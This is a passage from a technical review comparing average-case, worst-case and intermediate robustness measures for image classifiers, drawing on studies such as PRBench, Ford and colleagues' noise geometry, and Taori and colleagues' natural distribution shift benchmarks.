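Their own method, which trains on CVaR, scored 88.55% at the 1% tolerance, compared with 82.90% for the best of the other nine methods. It kept 93.82% accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy under attack was 0.71%, lower than the ordinary network's 1.25%. A classifier can therefore have the best score on an intermediate measure and almost no resistance to an attack program.

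### Why PRBench reached the opposite ranking

In *PRBench*, a much larger study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models, ten architectures and seven image datasets. They concluded that adversarial training generally improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. They describe this improvement as coming "for free", although adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

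Much of the conflict with Robey and colleagues comes from which images are counted. Zhang and colleagues compute quantile accuracy only over images that the classifier labels correctly before any disturbance. They argue that an image misclassified from the start has no robustness to measure, and they describe the earlier code's inclusion of such images as a possible inconsistency. But in the formula of Robey and colleagues, an image that stays misclassified counts as a failure, so including it does not raise the classifier's score.

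Multiplying the PRBench score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the classifier gets right both undisturbed and under at least 99% of random disturbances. The table shows this product for one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Pass at 1% tolerance, correct images only | Pass at 1% tolerance, all images | Accuracy under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
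| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | about 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 46.34% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four when only images classified correctly before the disturbance count, and the worst when all images do. The all-images column is the relevant one for forecasting how many errors users will see, because users see a wrong label whether or not the disturbance caused it. The other column helps separate the effect of disturbances from general accuracy, as effective robustness is also meant to do.

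The ranking in the all-images column depends on the size of the disturbances. The networks in the table were trained and tested at a radius of about 0.03. At a radius of 0.12, the average share of random disturbances that left correctly classified images correctly classified was 47.07% for ordinary training, 70.48% for training with random noise and 94.85% for adversarial training. After the same adjustment for clean accuracy, these shares become about 45%, 66% and 80%. So the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues holds for large random disturbances even when all images count.

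Their scores cannot capture very rare failures, because they estimate each image's failure share from 100 random disturbances. At a 1% tolerance, an image passes if at most one of the 100 fails. An image with a true failure share of 3% would pass about one time in five, and one with a failure share of 1 in 10,000 would almost always show no failures.

"Probabilistic robustness" also has two meanings. Zhao's *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) defines it as the share of random disturbances that leave the prediction unchanged. The mean of that share over images is an average-case measure. It becomes intermediate only with a tolerance, or with a tail measure such as CVaR in place of the mean. Zhang and colleagues report both the plain average and ProbAcc(ρ), and a reader who sees only the name "probabilistic robustness" could mistake one for the other.

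### Whether anyone checked the scores against deployment

In their main experiments, Rice and colleagues, Robey and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues compared training methods by their scores on computer-generated perturbations of standard test images. None tested whether those scores predict errors in a released system or on naturally shifted photographs. Their results show that intermediate measures differ from the mean and the maximum and that researchers can train for them, but leave open whether these measures predict failures better than the mean or maximum does.

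Rice and colleagues defend intermediate measures mainly by appealing to preferences, writing that "what people actually want in terms of robustness is precisely something in the middle". This may well be true, but the mean could still forecast failures better. They also argue that the worst case gives too much weight to disturbances that almost never occur, while random sampling can overlook small but important regions of high loss. That is a reason to expect intermediate measures to forecast failures better, but they didn't test whether this happens.

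Zhao argues that probabilistic robustness is more practical than worst-case robustness when nobody is attacking, because operators usually need the risk to be acceptably low, not zero. But a failure rate is a mean over realistic conditions, so this argument supports a good average-case measure at least as much as a tail measure. Zhao also notes that a model's score covers only part of a system, which may have backups and human oversight, and that how to rigorously infer the whole system's reliability from such scores is still an open question.

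*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* gives weak evidence that these scores contain information that ordinary accuracy does not. It compares two networks on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, under six simulated kinds of everyday image damage. ResNet-50 was more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images, but its probabilistic robustness was not consistently better. Two networks are too few to establish a pattern, and the study did not compare the scores with errors in clinical use.

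Average-case measures have had a more direct check. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of an image, using both simulated corruptions and images with real ones. Mean performance on the two kinds of data correlated strongly. Part of that correlation may reflect better models doing better on everything, and the images with real corruptions are test data, not records of use. Researchers could make the same comparison for the q-norm, quantile accuracy and CVaR by keeping the inputs fixed and changing only the aggregation rule.

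## The argument that deployment matches neither random nor optimal adversaries

Random-noise tests suit a world in which chance picks the inputs. Attack tests suit a world in which an opponent searches a fixed set and always finds the most damaging input. The usual case for intermediate measures is that deployed systems live in neither world. It has four steps:

1. In ordinary use, inputs are not random draws from a tester's noise distribution.
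2. Real attackers do not find the optimal input.
3. A measure predicts failures best when its way of selecting inputs resembles the way deployment selects them.
4. Intermediate measures select inputs more harshly than chance and less harshly than an optimal attacker, so they should predict best.

Rice and colleagues use this reasoning when they say that what people want lies "in the middle", and Robey and colleagues use it when they call adversarial training overly conservative. Steps 1 and 2 are largely true, but both support the conclusion less than they seem to.

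### Ordinary inputs

Cameras do not add independent noise to every pixel at a strength that a researcher chose. Small details of the test distribution can also change the result substantially. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network on the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The network labelled 57% of the images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but 10% when they used the benchmark's published files. Those files had gone through JPEG compression after the noise was added, which makes a difference that a person can hardly see.

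This mismatch is a reason to test on better inputs, but it is little help in choosing an aggregation rule. For ordinary use, a tester with the right mix of inputs would need only the mean.

A tail measure is useful when the tester can't match the mix of disturbances in deployment. If an operator trusts that no disturbance is more than 100 times as common in deployment as in the test, the mean of the worst 1% of results (the CVaR) is a ceiling on the failure rate. For the invented classifier that fails on 1 in 10,000 disturbances, the ceiling is 1%. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%, so the ceiling is a useful guarantee but doesn't predict the rate precisely. It also covers only disturbances that were in the test, so if the tester left out fog, it doesn't account for failures in fog.

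### What attackers are free to do

The best-known source for the claim about attackers is *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018). They found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small norm ball. They then looked for a real product that someone would attack under those rules, with changes too small for a person to notice, and found no compelling example at the time.

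The real attackers they describe have other constraints. People who illegally stream a boxing match need viewers to enjoy it, and the viewers don't mind visible changes to the picture. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Malware authors need only a program that still works. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. (Wind does it too, so the car's designers have to handle the case anyway.)

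Real attackers don't solve the optimization problem in the standard test, mostly because they face a different problem. Their search may be much weaker than an attack program's, but they can choose from far more varied inputs. Gilmer and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had managed to break within its norm ball, and altered the images in crude ways that left the digits readable. One kind of alteration reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another, which used no knowledge of the model, needed a median of six queries to cause an error. Attack accuracy was too optimistic a forecast here, even for an attacker with very little skill. Steps 2 and 4 place real attackers between random and optimal by assuming that all attackers choose from the same set of inputs, an assumption that is often false.

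In their simplest attack, the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the system gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on such images. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had 94.85% accuracy on unmodified images and the adversarially trained one had 83.83%. With ten independent images, the test set attack would succeed about 41% of the time against the first network and 83% of the time against the second. The ranking reverses for accuracy on adversarially perturbed images, which was 0% for the first network and 46.34% for the second.

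### Sharing, automation and single catastrophes

Other facts about attackers favour harsher measures. Most of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues treats a classifier with more errors in its input space as easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, argues separately in the paper that the volume of errors usually doesn't matter, and that the facts relevant to security include whether errors are easy to find, common to many models and repeatable.

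If attackers publish what works, they effectively pool their tries. Suppose each random try succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000. One attacker with 100 tries succeeds about 1% of the time. A thousand such attackers who share their results have 100,000 tries between them, and at least one try is almost certain to succeed. A measure based on one attacker's 100 tries would greatly underestimate the group's chance of success.

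Automation has a different effect because a program doesn't draw inputs at random. Goodfellow's example is a well-known one-step attack program that causes an error with very high probability on most undefended models. The inputs it can produce occupy zero volume in the space of all inputs, so the failure rate under random disturbances doesn't show how fast the program succeeds. The best-of-k formula has this problem whenever p comes from random noise.

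Sometimes a single successful attack does all the damage, for example by releasing information that nobody can take back. The operator then needs to know the chance that at least one of everyone's attempts succeeds, and a tolerance of 1% is far too high.

Some facts favour milder measures. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user after the first prohibited upload, and that defenders who see an attack can train a new model against it. How many tries real attackers make is an empirical question, covered in a later section. But even a very large number of tries is not the same as the worst case within a norm ball, because attackers may try inputs outside the ball.

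### The defence of worst-case testing

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a reason to test against strong attacks even when nobody is attacking. Suppose one system fails once in a billion uses and another never fails. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, but an adversary who searches for failures may reveal it quickly. They argue that if a powerful adversary tries and fails to make a system misbehave, this is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either.

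Defenders of worst-case testing also reject the idea that a test should assume a typical attacker's knowledge. Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because designs are hard to keep secret. A system that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, whereas success against uninformed attackers proves little. On this view, the fact that real attackers fall short of the optimum does not count against worst-case tests, because the tests are meant to cover all attackers rather than represent any particular one.

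Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly and that a model that resists them may not resist realistic attacks. They defend testing against norm-bounded attacks as a well-defined exercise, and consider it almost certain that a model that fails this test will also fail under more realistic conditions.

A failed attack is evidence only about the inputs the adversary was allowed to search, which limits its value as a forecast. Ford and colleagues found that, under the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 85.7% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate, although the second was much harder to attack. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) also argues that adversarial robustness is not necessarily a valid measure of robustness to changes that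 arise by chance.

A successful attack is also a poor basis for ranking models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the ordinary network and those trained on random noise or CVaR all scored about 0% under the strongest attack. That is a good reason to distrust all three in a hostile setting, but a buyer can't use it to determine which will fail least often.

### From resemblance to the middle

Step 3 is plausible, but a test's resemblance to deployment is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting failures there. A failure rate on unrealistically difficult prompts can rank systems correctly, and a perfectly realistic test can be too small to contain any failures. Even if step 3 is right, deployment can lie between the two extremes without any tail measure describing it.

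Goodfellow's passage contains a good example. It is usually too optimistic, he writes, to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. If a is the share of inputs that come from attackers, the expected error rate is

(1 − a) × error on ordinary inputs + a × error under attack

This is an average of the two extreme measures. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model is better than an undefended one if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and use the attack in the test. A second defended model did better than the undefended one under attack and better than the first defended one on ordinary inputs, but it was not the best choice at any share of attackers. For the two ResNet-18 networks above, the same formula puts the break-even share of attackers at about 19%. The operator needs an estimate of a, which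 may be hard to get, but doesn't need a quantile or a q-norm.

Many measures also fall between the average case and the worst case. A tester can soften the worst case by tolerating a share of failures, limiting the number of tries or shrinking the radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting the full robustness–perturbation curve, which gives the share of inputs still classified correctly at each radius. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, propose adversarial sparsity, which measures how hard it is to find a successful disturbance when the search is restricted to certain directions. They report that it distinguishes useless defences from partly effective ones that look equally broken when judged by accuracy under attack. Rice and colleagues found that the ranking of classifiers can change with q, so these measures can't all be the best predictor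 of the same failures, and steps 1 to 3 don't establish which one is.

The choice of inputs may matter more than any of this. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled image task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, on images that people also found difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When Kindermans and Staats restricted the search to images that the task could actually produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the rest were near the boundary. They were still searching for the worst case and had changed only the set of allowed inputs. The task was artificial and they approximated training on unlimited data, so the figure may not hold for photographs. It does show that the result of a worst-case measure can depend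 heavily on which inputs it covers.

### The redundancy objection

A different objection is that the choice of measure hardly matters because all the measures capture the same thing. It starts from a geometric argument in the paper by Ford and colleagues. A photograph is treated as a point in a space with one axis for each pixel value, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is assumed to be flat, at distance d from that point.

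Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Most of this noise moves the point parallel to the boundary, which has no effect on the answer. The only part that matters is the movement straight towards the boundary, and this is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. An error occurs when it exceeds d, so the error rate is

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

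d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

At an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 2.33σ away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the length of the noise does, and is typically σ√n for n pixel values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its noise is about 388σ long. The nearest error is about 167 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy.

A network that gets 1% of noisy copies wrong should have errors very close to the original input, and this is enough to explain adversarial examples. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives a related result for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. The amount of noise needed to cause errors grows in proportion to the distance to the boundary times the square root of the number of dimensions. A similar estimate holds when the boundary is only approximately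 flat near the input.

If every boundary were flat, d would determine all the measures for a given photograph. A photograph would pass a quantile test with tolerance ρ exactly when d is at least −σ Φ⁻¹(ρ). With σ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 1%, passing would be equivalent to surviving every attack within an ℓ2 radius of 0.23. Each tolerance would correspond to one point on the robustness–perturbation curve, so intermediate measures would add nothing to that curve.

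The measures would then rank photographs identically and would usually rank models alike. The order of two models could still depend on the measure, because each model has a distribution of distances. Suppose every photograph is 0.1 from model A's boundary, while for model B half are at 0.05 and half at 0.3. Under noise with σ = 0.2, B makes fewer errors than A (23.4% of noisy copies against 30.9%), but an attack with radius 0.075 succeeds on half of the photographs against B and none against A. The rankings are certain to agree only when one model's distances are at least as large as the other's at every percentile.

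If the decision boundary is flat, the measures would also differ in how easily a tester can estimate them. An error rate of one in a billion under noise with σ = 0.1 then corresponds to a distance of 0.6 from the image to the nearest error. A million noisy copies would almost certainly show no errors, but a competent attack program would probably find one. This example comes from Carlini and colleagues, with the distance added here, and it shows why their argument works for a flat boundary. The argument can fail badly when the boundary is not flat. Noise with σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5, so an adversary who found nothing within 0.6 has not examined any of the places where the noise usually lands.

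### Where the link holds and where it breaks

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used an attack program to search for the nearest error. Most images were close to the line for a flat boundary, including when the networks had been trained on noisy images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. The formula put the nearest "poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

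Other work also suggests that decision boundaries are often nearly flat near an image. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, estimate a network's error rate under noise by replacing the network with a linear one around each input. The method is exact for linear models, and its error grows with the amount of noise and the curvature of the boundary. They found it accurate for standard networks, where plain sampling needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image to converge. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), most networks, like linear classifiers, fail only under very strong random noise, although the boundary can be highly curved in some directions.

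Part of the link follows from a theorem that holds for any classifier. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to it, so making their noisy images much harder to attack would require reducing the errors under noise. The theorem does not limit the distance from the clean photograph to an error.

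The link is weakest for networks trained to resist attacks, called adversarially trained networks. The one in this test departed furthest from the line, with errors further away than its noise results implied. The link failed completely for an adversarially trained network that classified handwritten digits. That network resisted small attacks but was 78.2% accurate with Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With pepper noise, another kind of random noise, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%.

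Results on corrupted images were mixed. Ford and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on the standard corruptions. The table gives the accuracy of three of them, averaged over five severities, and omits the fourth, which was trained on stronger noise.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.3% | 59.3% | 75.3% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
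| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training greatly improved performance on noise, as the geometry implies, but considerably worsened it on fog and low contrast. An operator whose cameras face fog would choose the normally trained network, though neither the attack results nor the average over all corruptions would have suggested that choice.

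Noise tests were still a good way to catch false claims of robustness to attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had looked strong only because they disrupted the attack programs' search for errors. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, and this test takes far less work than a careful attack.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) calls the link a natural explanation of adversarial vulnerability, but notes that it does not explain the errors under noise and that some adversarial examples violate local linearity.

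Later studies found that developers can improve average-case or worst-case robustness at the expense of the other. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, trained networks with a penalty or a reward for units that respond mainly to one class. Discouraging such units raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17% and helped with all 15 corruptions, but made the network easier to attack. Their average-case and worst-case tests use different inputs as well as different aggregation rules, so the comparison can't show that a mean and a maximum over the same disturbances disagree.

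The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to that test because it uses random disturbances and attacks of similar size. At a radius of about 0.03, a ResNet-18 trained on random noise kept its correct label on 99.12% of random disturbances, and an adversarially trained one on 99.63%. Random disturbances that small barely distinguish the two networks, although only the adversarially trained one had any resistance to the strongest attack.

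Even among the six adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks in that study, the intermediate and worst-case measures rank the networks differently. Pass rates at a 1% tolerance, counting only images that each network labels correctly without perturbation, range from 97.85% to 98.22%. The rank correlation between these rates and accuracy under the strongest attack is −0.26. If all images count, as they do in the attack score, the correlation is −0.71, mainly because the networks that resisted attacks best tended to be less accurate on clean images. Six networks of one design are a small sample, and the pass rates are so close that sampling error could reorder them. But these results don't support treating an intermediate measure and a worst-case measure as interchangeable.

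## Evidence from image classifiers on naturally shifted data

Since about 2019, researchers have built test sets of unedited photographs that differ from a classifier's training images. These photographs are closer to ordinary use than images with simulated fog, so they allow a better check of a robustness score. The best-known study of this kind found that, after adjusting for ordinary accuracy, accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy under attack are at most weak predictors of performance on such photographs. Later studies found exceptions for some kinds of shift, but hardly any of this work involves intermediate measures.

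### How much ordinary accuracy already predicts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and collected about a billion predictions. The classifiers included 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without a robustness intervention. Another 86 had an intervention, such as adversarial training or altered training images, and 30 were trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set contains.

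Four of the natural test sets contain new images of the same kinds of objects. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's original collection procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. The other two, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, consist of single frames from videos. People reviewed the labels in all four, so an ideal classifier would do about as well on them as on ImageNet.

Real classifiers are less accurate on naturally shifted data, but their accuracy there closely follows their accuracy on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues plotted standard models' accuracy on each shifted dataset against their ImageNet accuracy and fitted a line. They used the logit of each accuracy, log(acc / (1 − acc)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The r² of the fit, which is the share of the variation between models that the line explains, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, 0.95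 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust. The fit on YTBB-Robust is probably looser because its categories match ImageNet's poorly.

For photographs like these, ordinary accuracy is therefore nearly enough to rank standard classifiers, but not to forecast their error rates. The classifiers lose accuracy on the new photographs, and a tester can measure the drop only by labelling some of the images.

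The tight fit also leaves little variation for a robustness measure to explain. Among the more accurate networks, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about 2 points, for a network trained on 11,000 classes of images instead of 1,000. Training on 300 million extra images reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points for one network, but another network trained on the same images was 0.23 points below the fitted line. When Taori and colleagues removed up to 31 of every 32 ImageNet training images, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change.

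### Corruption and attack scores after adjusting for accuracy

Taori and colleagues tested whether synthetic robustness carries over to natural shifts by correlating non-standard networks' effective robustness on synthetic tests with their effective robustness on natural ones. The synthetic tests measured mean accuracy over 38 kinds of corruption and mean accuracy under four small norm-bounded attacks. With ImageNetV2 as the natural test, the Pearson correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. The corruption scores therefore account for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

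Three versions of the same network, a ResNet-50, show the pattern.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on corruptions | Mean accuracy under attack | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.1% | 41.6% | 21.2% | −0.8 points |
| Heavily altered images | 75.8% | 58.3% | 33.7% | −0.1 points |
| Images with Gaussian noise | 70.3% | 40.7% | about 64% | +0.3 points |

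Training on altered images raised accuracy on corrupted images by 17 points, and adding noise tripled accuracy under adversarial attack. Neither changed effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by much more than a point.

The results vary considerably across the natural test sets. The next table gives correlations from the study's appendix, where the ImageNetV2 figures differ from those above by 0.01. JPEG compression and low contrast are two of the 38 corruptions. "Worst frame" is a harsher way of scoring the videos.

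| Natural test | All corruptions | Attacks | JPEG compression | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frame | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frame | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.80 | −0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
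| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

The study's summary, "at most weakly predictive", fits ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. It understates the relationship for video frames, where corruption scores have correlations of 0.5 or more. Some single corruptions are also better predictors than the average of all 38. For example, accuracy on the benchmark's published brightness files correlates at 0.56 with ImageNetV2 and 0.48 with ObjectNet.

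A correlation like this can disappear once developers train for the measure. Networks trained on brightened images gained no notable effective robustness on new photographs. Another network, trained on changes in colour saturation, lost only 1% of its accuracy under such changes, while an ordinary network lost 12%. On video, the saturation-trained network lost 18% and the ordinary one 19%. A saturation test would therefore have greatly overstated the trained network's advantage on video.

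Adjusting for ordinary accuracy can substantially change a conclusion. Gu and colleagues had earlier reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and accuracy on video. Taori and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 with effective robustness on video, which adjusts for ordinary accuracy. They suggest that the earlier correlations were higher partly because accurate networks do better on both tests, and partly because the two groups prepared the videos differently.

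Researchers built ImageNet-A from photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to chance on the set. Among more accurate networks, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy corresponds to at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The set therefore measures how well a network avoids one older network's mistakes. The same caution applies when testers assemble hard cases by attacking one system and then use them to score another.

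### The worst frame of a video

Worst-frame accuracy is the closest these natural tests come to an intermediate measure. For each video, a classifier gets credit only if it correctly labels an anchor frame and each of up to 20 neighbouring frames. This is a best-of-k test with k around 20, applied to frames that a camera recorded, with no search for bad ones.

Counting a video as a failure if any frame is mislabelled can be much harsher than averaging over frames. If a network mislabelled each of 21 frames independently with a probability of 2%, it would fail on about 35% of videos. The actual figure is lower for the same error rate per frame, because a network that mislabels one frame will often mislabel the next. The rule suits a product such as an alarm that reacts to every frame, since one wrong frame makes it fail. It is less suitable for a system that takes a vote among frames, because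 one wrong frame usually doesn't change the result.

Adversarially trained networks had higher worst-frame accuracy than standard networks with the same anchor-frame accuracy, by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust. But their anchor-frame accuracy was lower, and among versions of ResNet-50, adversarial training reduced worst-frame accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 points on YTBB-Robust. An operator who switched to one of these networks would usually have seen more failures, even when counting failures by the worst frame.

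These results show that resistance to tiny pixel changes partly carries over to the small changes between real video frames, but not that resistance to attacks leads to fewer errors. They also can't show that an intermediate measure predicts failures, because Taori and colleagues used worst-frame accuracy only as an outcome and never tested it as a predictor.

In the table, attack scores correlate at 0.30 and 0.35 with effective robustness on single frames, but at 0.84 and 0.70 with effective robustness on the worst frame of the same videos. The difference may arise because a test predicts best when it uses the same aggregation rule as the outcome, but it may also come from a change in baseline. Effective robustness is relative to ImageNet accuracy for single frames and to accuracy on the anchor frames for worst frames.

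JPEG compression is a stronger reason for doubt. Its score is a plain mean over five severities, yet it correlates with worst-frame performance at 0.80 and 0.62, almost as well as the attack score, which comes from a search for the worst input. This is probably because adversarially trained networks perform well under fine-grained changes of every kind. They also perform badly at low contrast, as Ford and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, which would explain why accuracy on low-contrast images correlates negatively with worst-frame performance.

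### Simulated blur and real blur

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) provide the main opposing evidence in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects together with the word "blurry", and tested ten networks on them. Every intervention that improved results on simulated corruptions also improved results on these photographs.

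The table gives the rank correlation between each of three possible scores and the error rate on real blurry photographs, calculated from the error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues published.

| Score | Rank correlation with error on real blur |
|---|---|
| Error on ordinary ImageNet images | 0.47 |
| Mean error over all 15 simulated corruptions | 0.83 |
| Mean error over four simulated blurs | 0.94 |

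Here a robustness score is clearly a better predictor than ordinary accuracy. Without the adversarially trained network, which did worst on all of these tests, the figures are 0.27, 0.77 and 0.92. Ten networks are a small sample, but the order makes sense, since the score predicts better as its inputs become more like the ones in use. All three scores are means, so the whole improvement comes from the choice of inputs. Agnihotri and colleagues similarly found that mean performance on simulated corruptions tracks performance on real ones.

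The advantage disappears when the shift is unrelated to image quality. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognize types of shop from Google Street View pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and tested them on pictures from France. Part of their motivation was that classifiers for a diabetic eye disease had done worse in Thai clinics than in the laboratory.

| Training | Error, same region | Error, older camera | Error, France |
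|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 28.6% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 55.4% |

The error rate doubles in France with every training method. DeepAugment, which trains on images distorted by another neural network, had the lowest error of these five methods on simulated corruptions but was one of the two worst on French shops. The methods rank in almost the same order by ordinary error in the home region as by error in France. In a similar test on clothing photographs, which varied the size, angle and visibility of the garments, most improvements also followed from better ordinary performance.

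Simulated corruptions were useful again on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 63.9% on these renditions, and combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowered it to 53.2% while barely changing the error on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training narrowed the gap between the error rates on ordinary photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because it raised the error on ordinary photographs from 7.9% to 25.1%. It also raised the error on renditions from 63.9% to 68.6%.

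Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their study and partly agreed. The best of those networks had 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Across all the networks they compared, corruption scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Among networks with robustness interventions other than adversarial training, the correlation was 0.76. The two groups therefore disagree less about the data than about the main conclusion. Scores on simulated corruptions can predict robustness to natural shifts in texture and sharpness, but they have failed to predict robustness to shifts in place or in how people collected the photographs.

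### Choosing a better set of corruptions

If the inputs matter this much, testers may be able to choose corruptions that better predict robustness to natural shifts. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this with 40 candidate corruptions. They treated two corruptions as overlapping if training a network on one makes it better at handling the other, and used the overlaps to sort the 40 into six groups, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions.

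They then assembled thousands of benchmarks at random from these groups. For each benchmark, they measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost on it and how much the same networks lost on five natural test sets, and correlated the two. The average correlation rose with the variety of corruptions:

- 0.67 for six corruptions from two groups
- 0.72 for six corruptions, one from each group
- 0.75 for 18 corruptions, three from each group

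Two existing benchmarks, one of them ImageNet-C, had average correlations of 0.70 and 0.65. The balance between groups of corruptions also mattered. When Laugros and colleagues replaced some corruptions in a 12-corruption benchmark so that a few groups dominated, the average correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68.

Their advice on variety and balance is useful, but it concerns only which inputs to average over. The size of the correlations is harder to interpret. On ImageNetV2, the existing benchmarks had correlations of 0.86 and 0.92, compared with 0.79 for the new ones, but Taori and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.24 between corruption scores and performance on the same photographs.

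Much of this difference probably comes from how the outcome was measured. Laugros and colleagues used the drop in accuracy from ordinary to shifted images, which tends to be smaller for networks with higher ordinary accuracy, an effect that effective robustness removes. They report checking that the networks had comparable ordinary accuracy, but their sample ranges from a ResNet-18 to a much larger network trained on Instagram photographs. Without ordinary accuracy as a competing predictor, their correlation of 0.75 doesn't show that a corruption test adds any predictive information beyond it.

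### Where the accuracy trend holds

The linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy also appears outside ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and tested them on many pairs of data sets. They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale. The table gives a selection of their results.

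| Shift | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a new collection of the same kind (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 to 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
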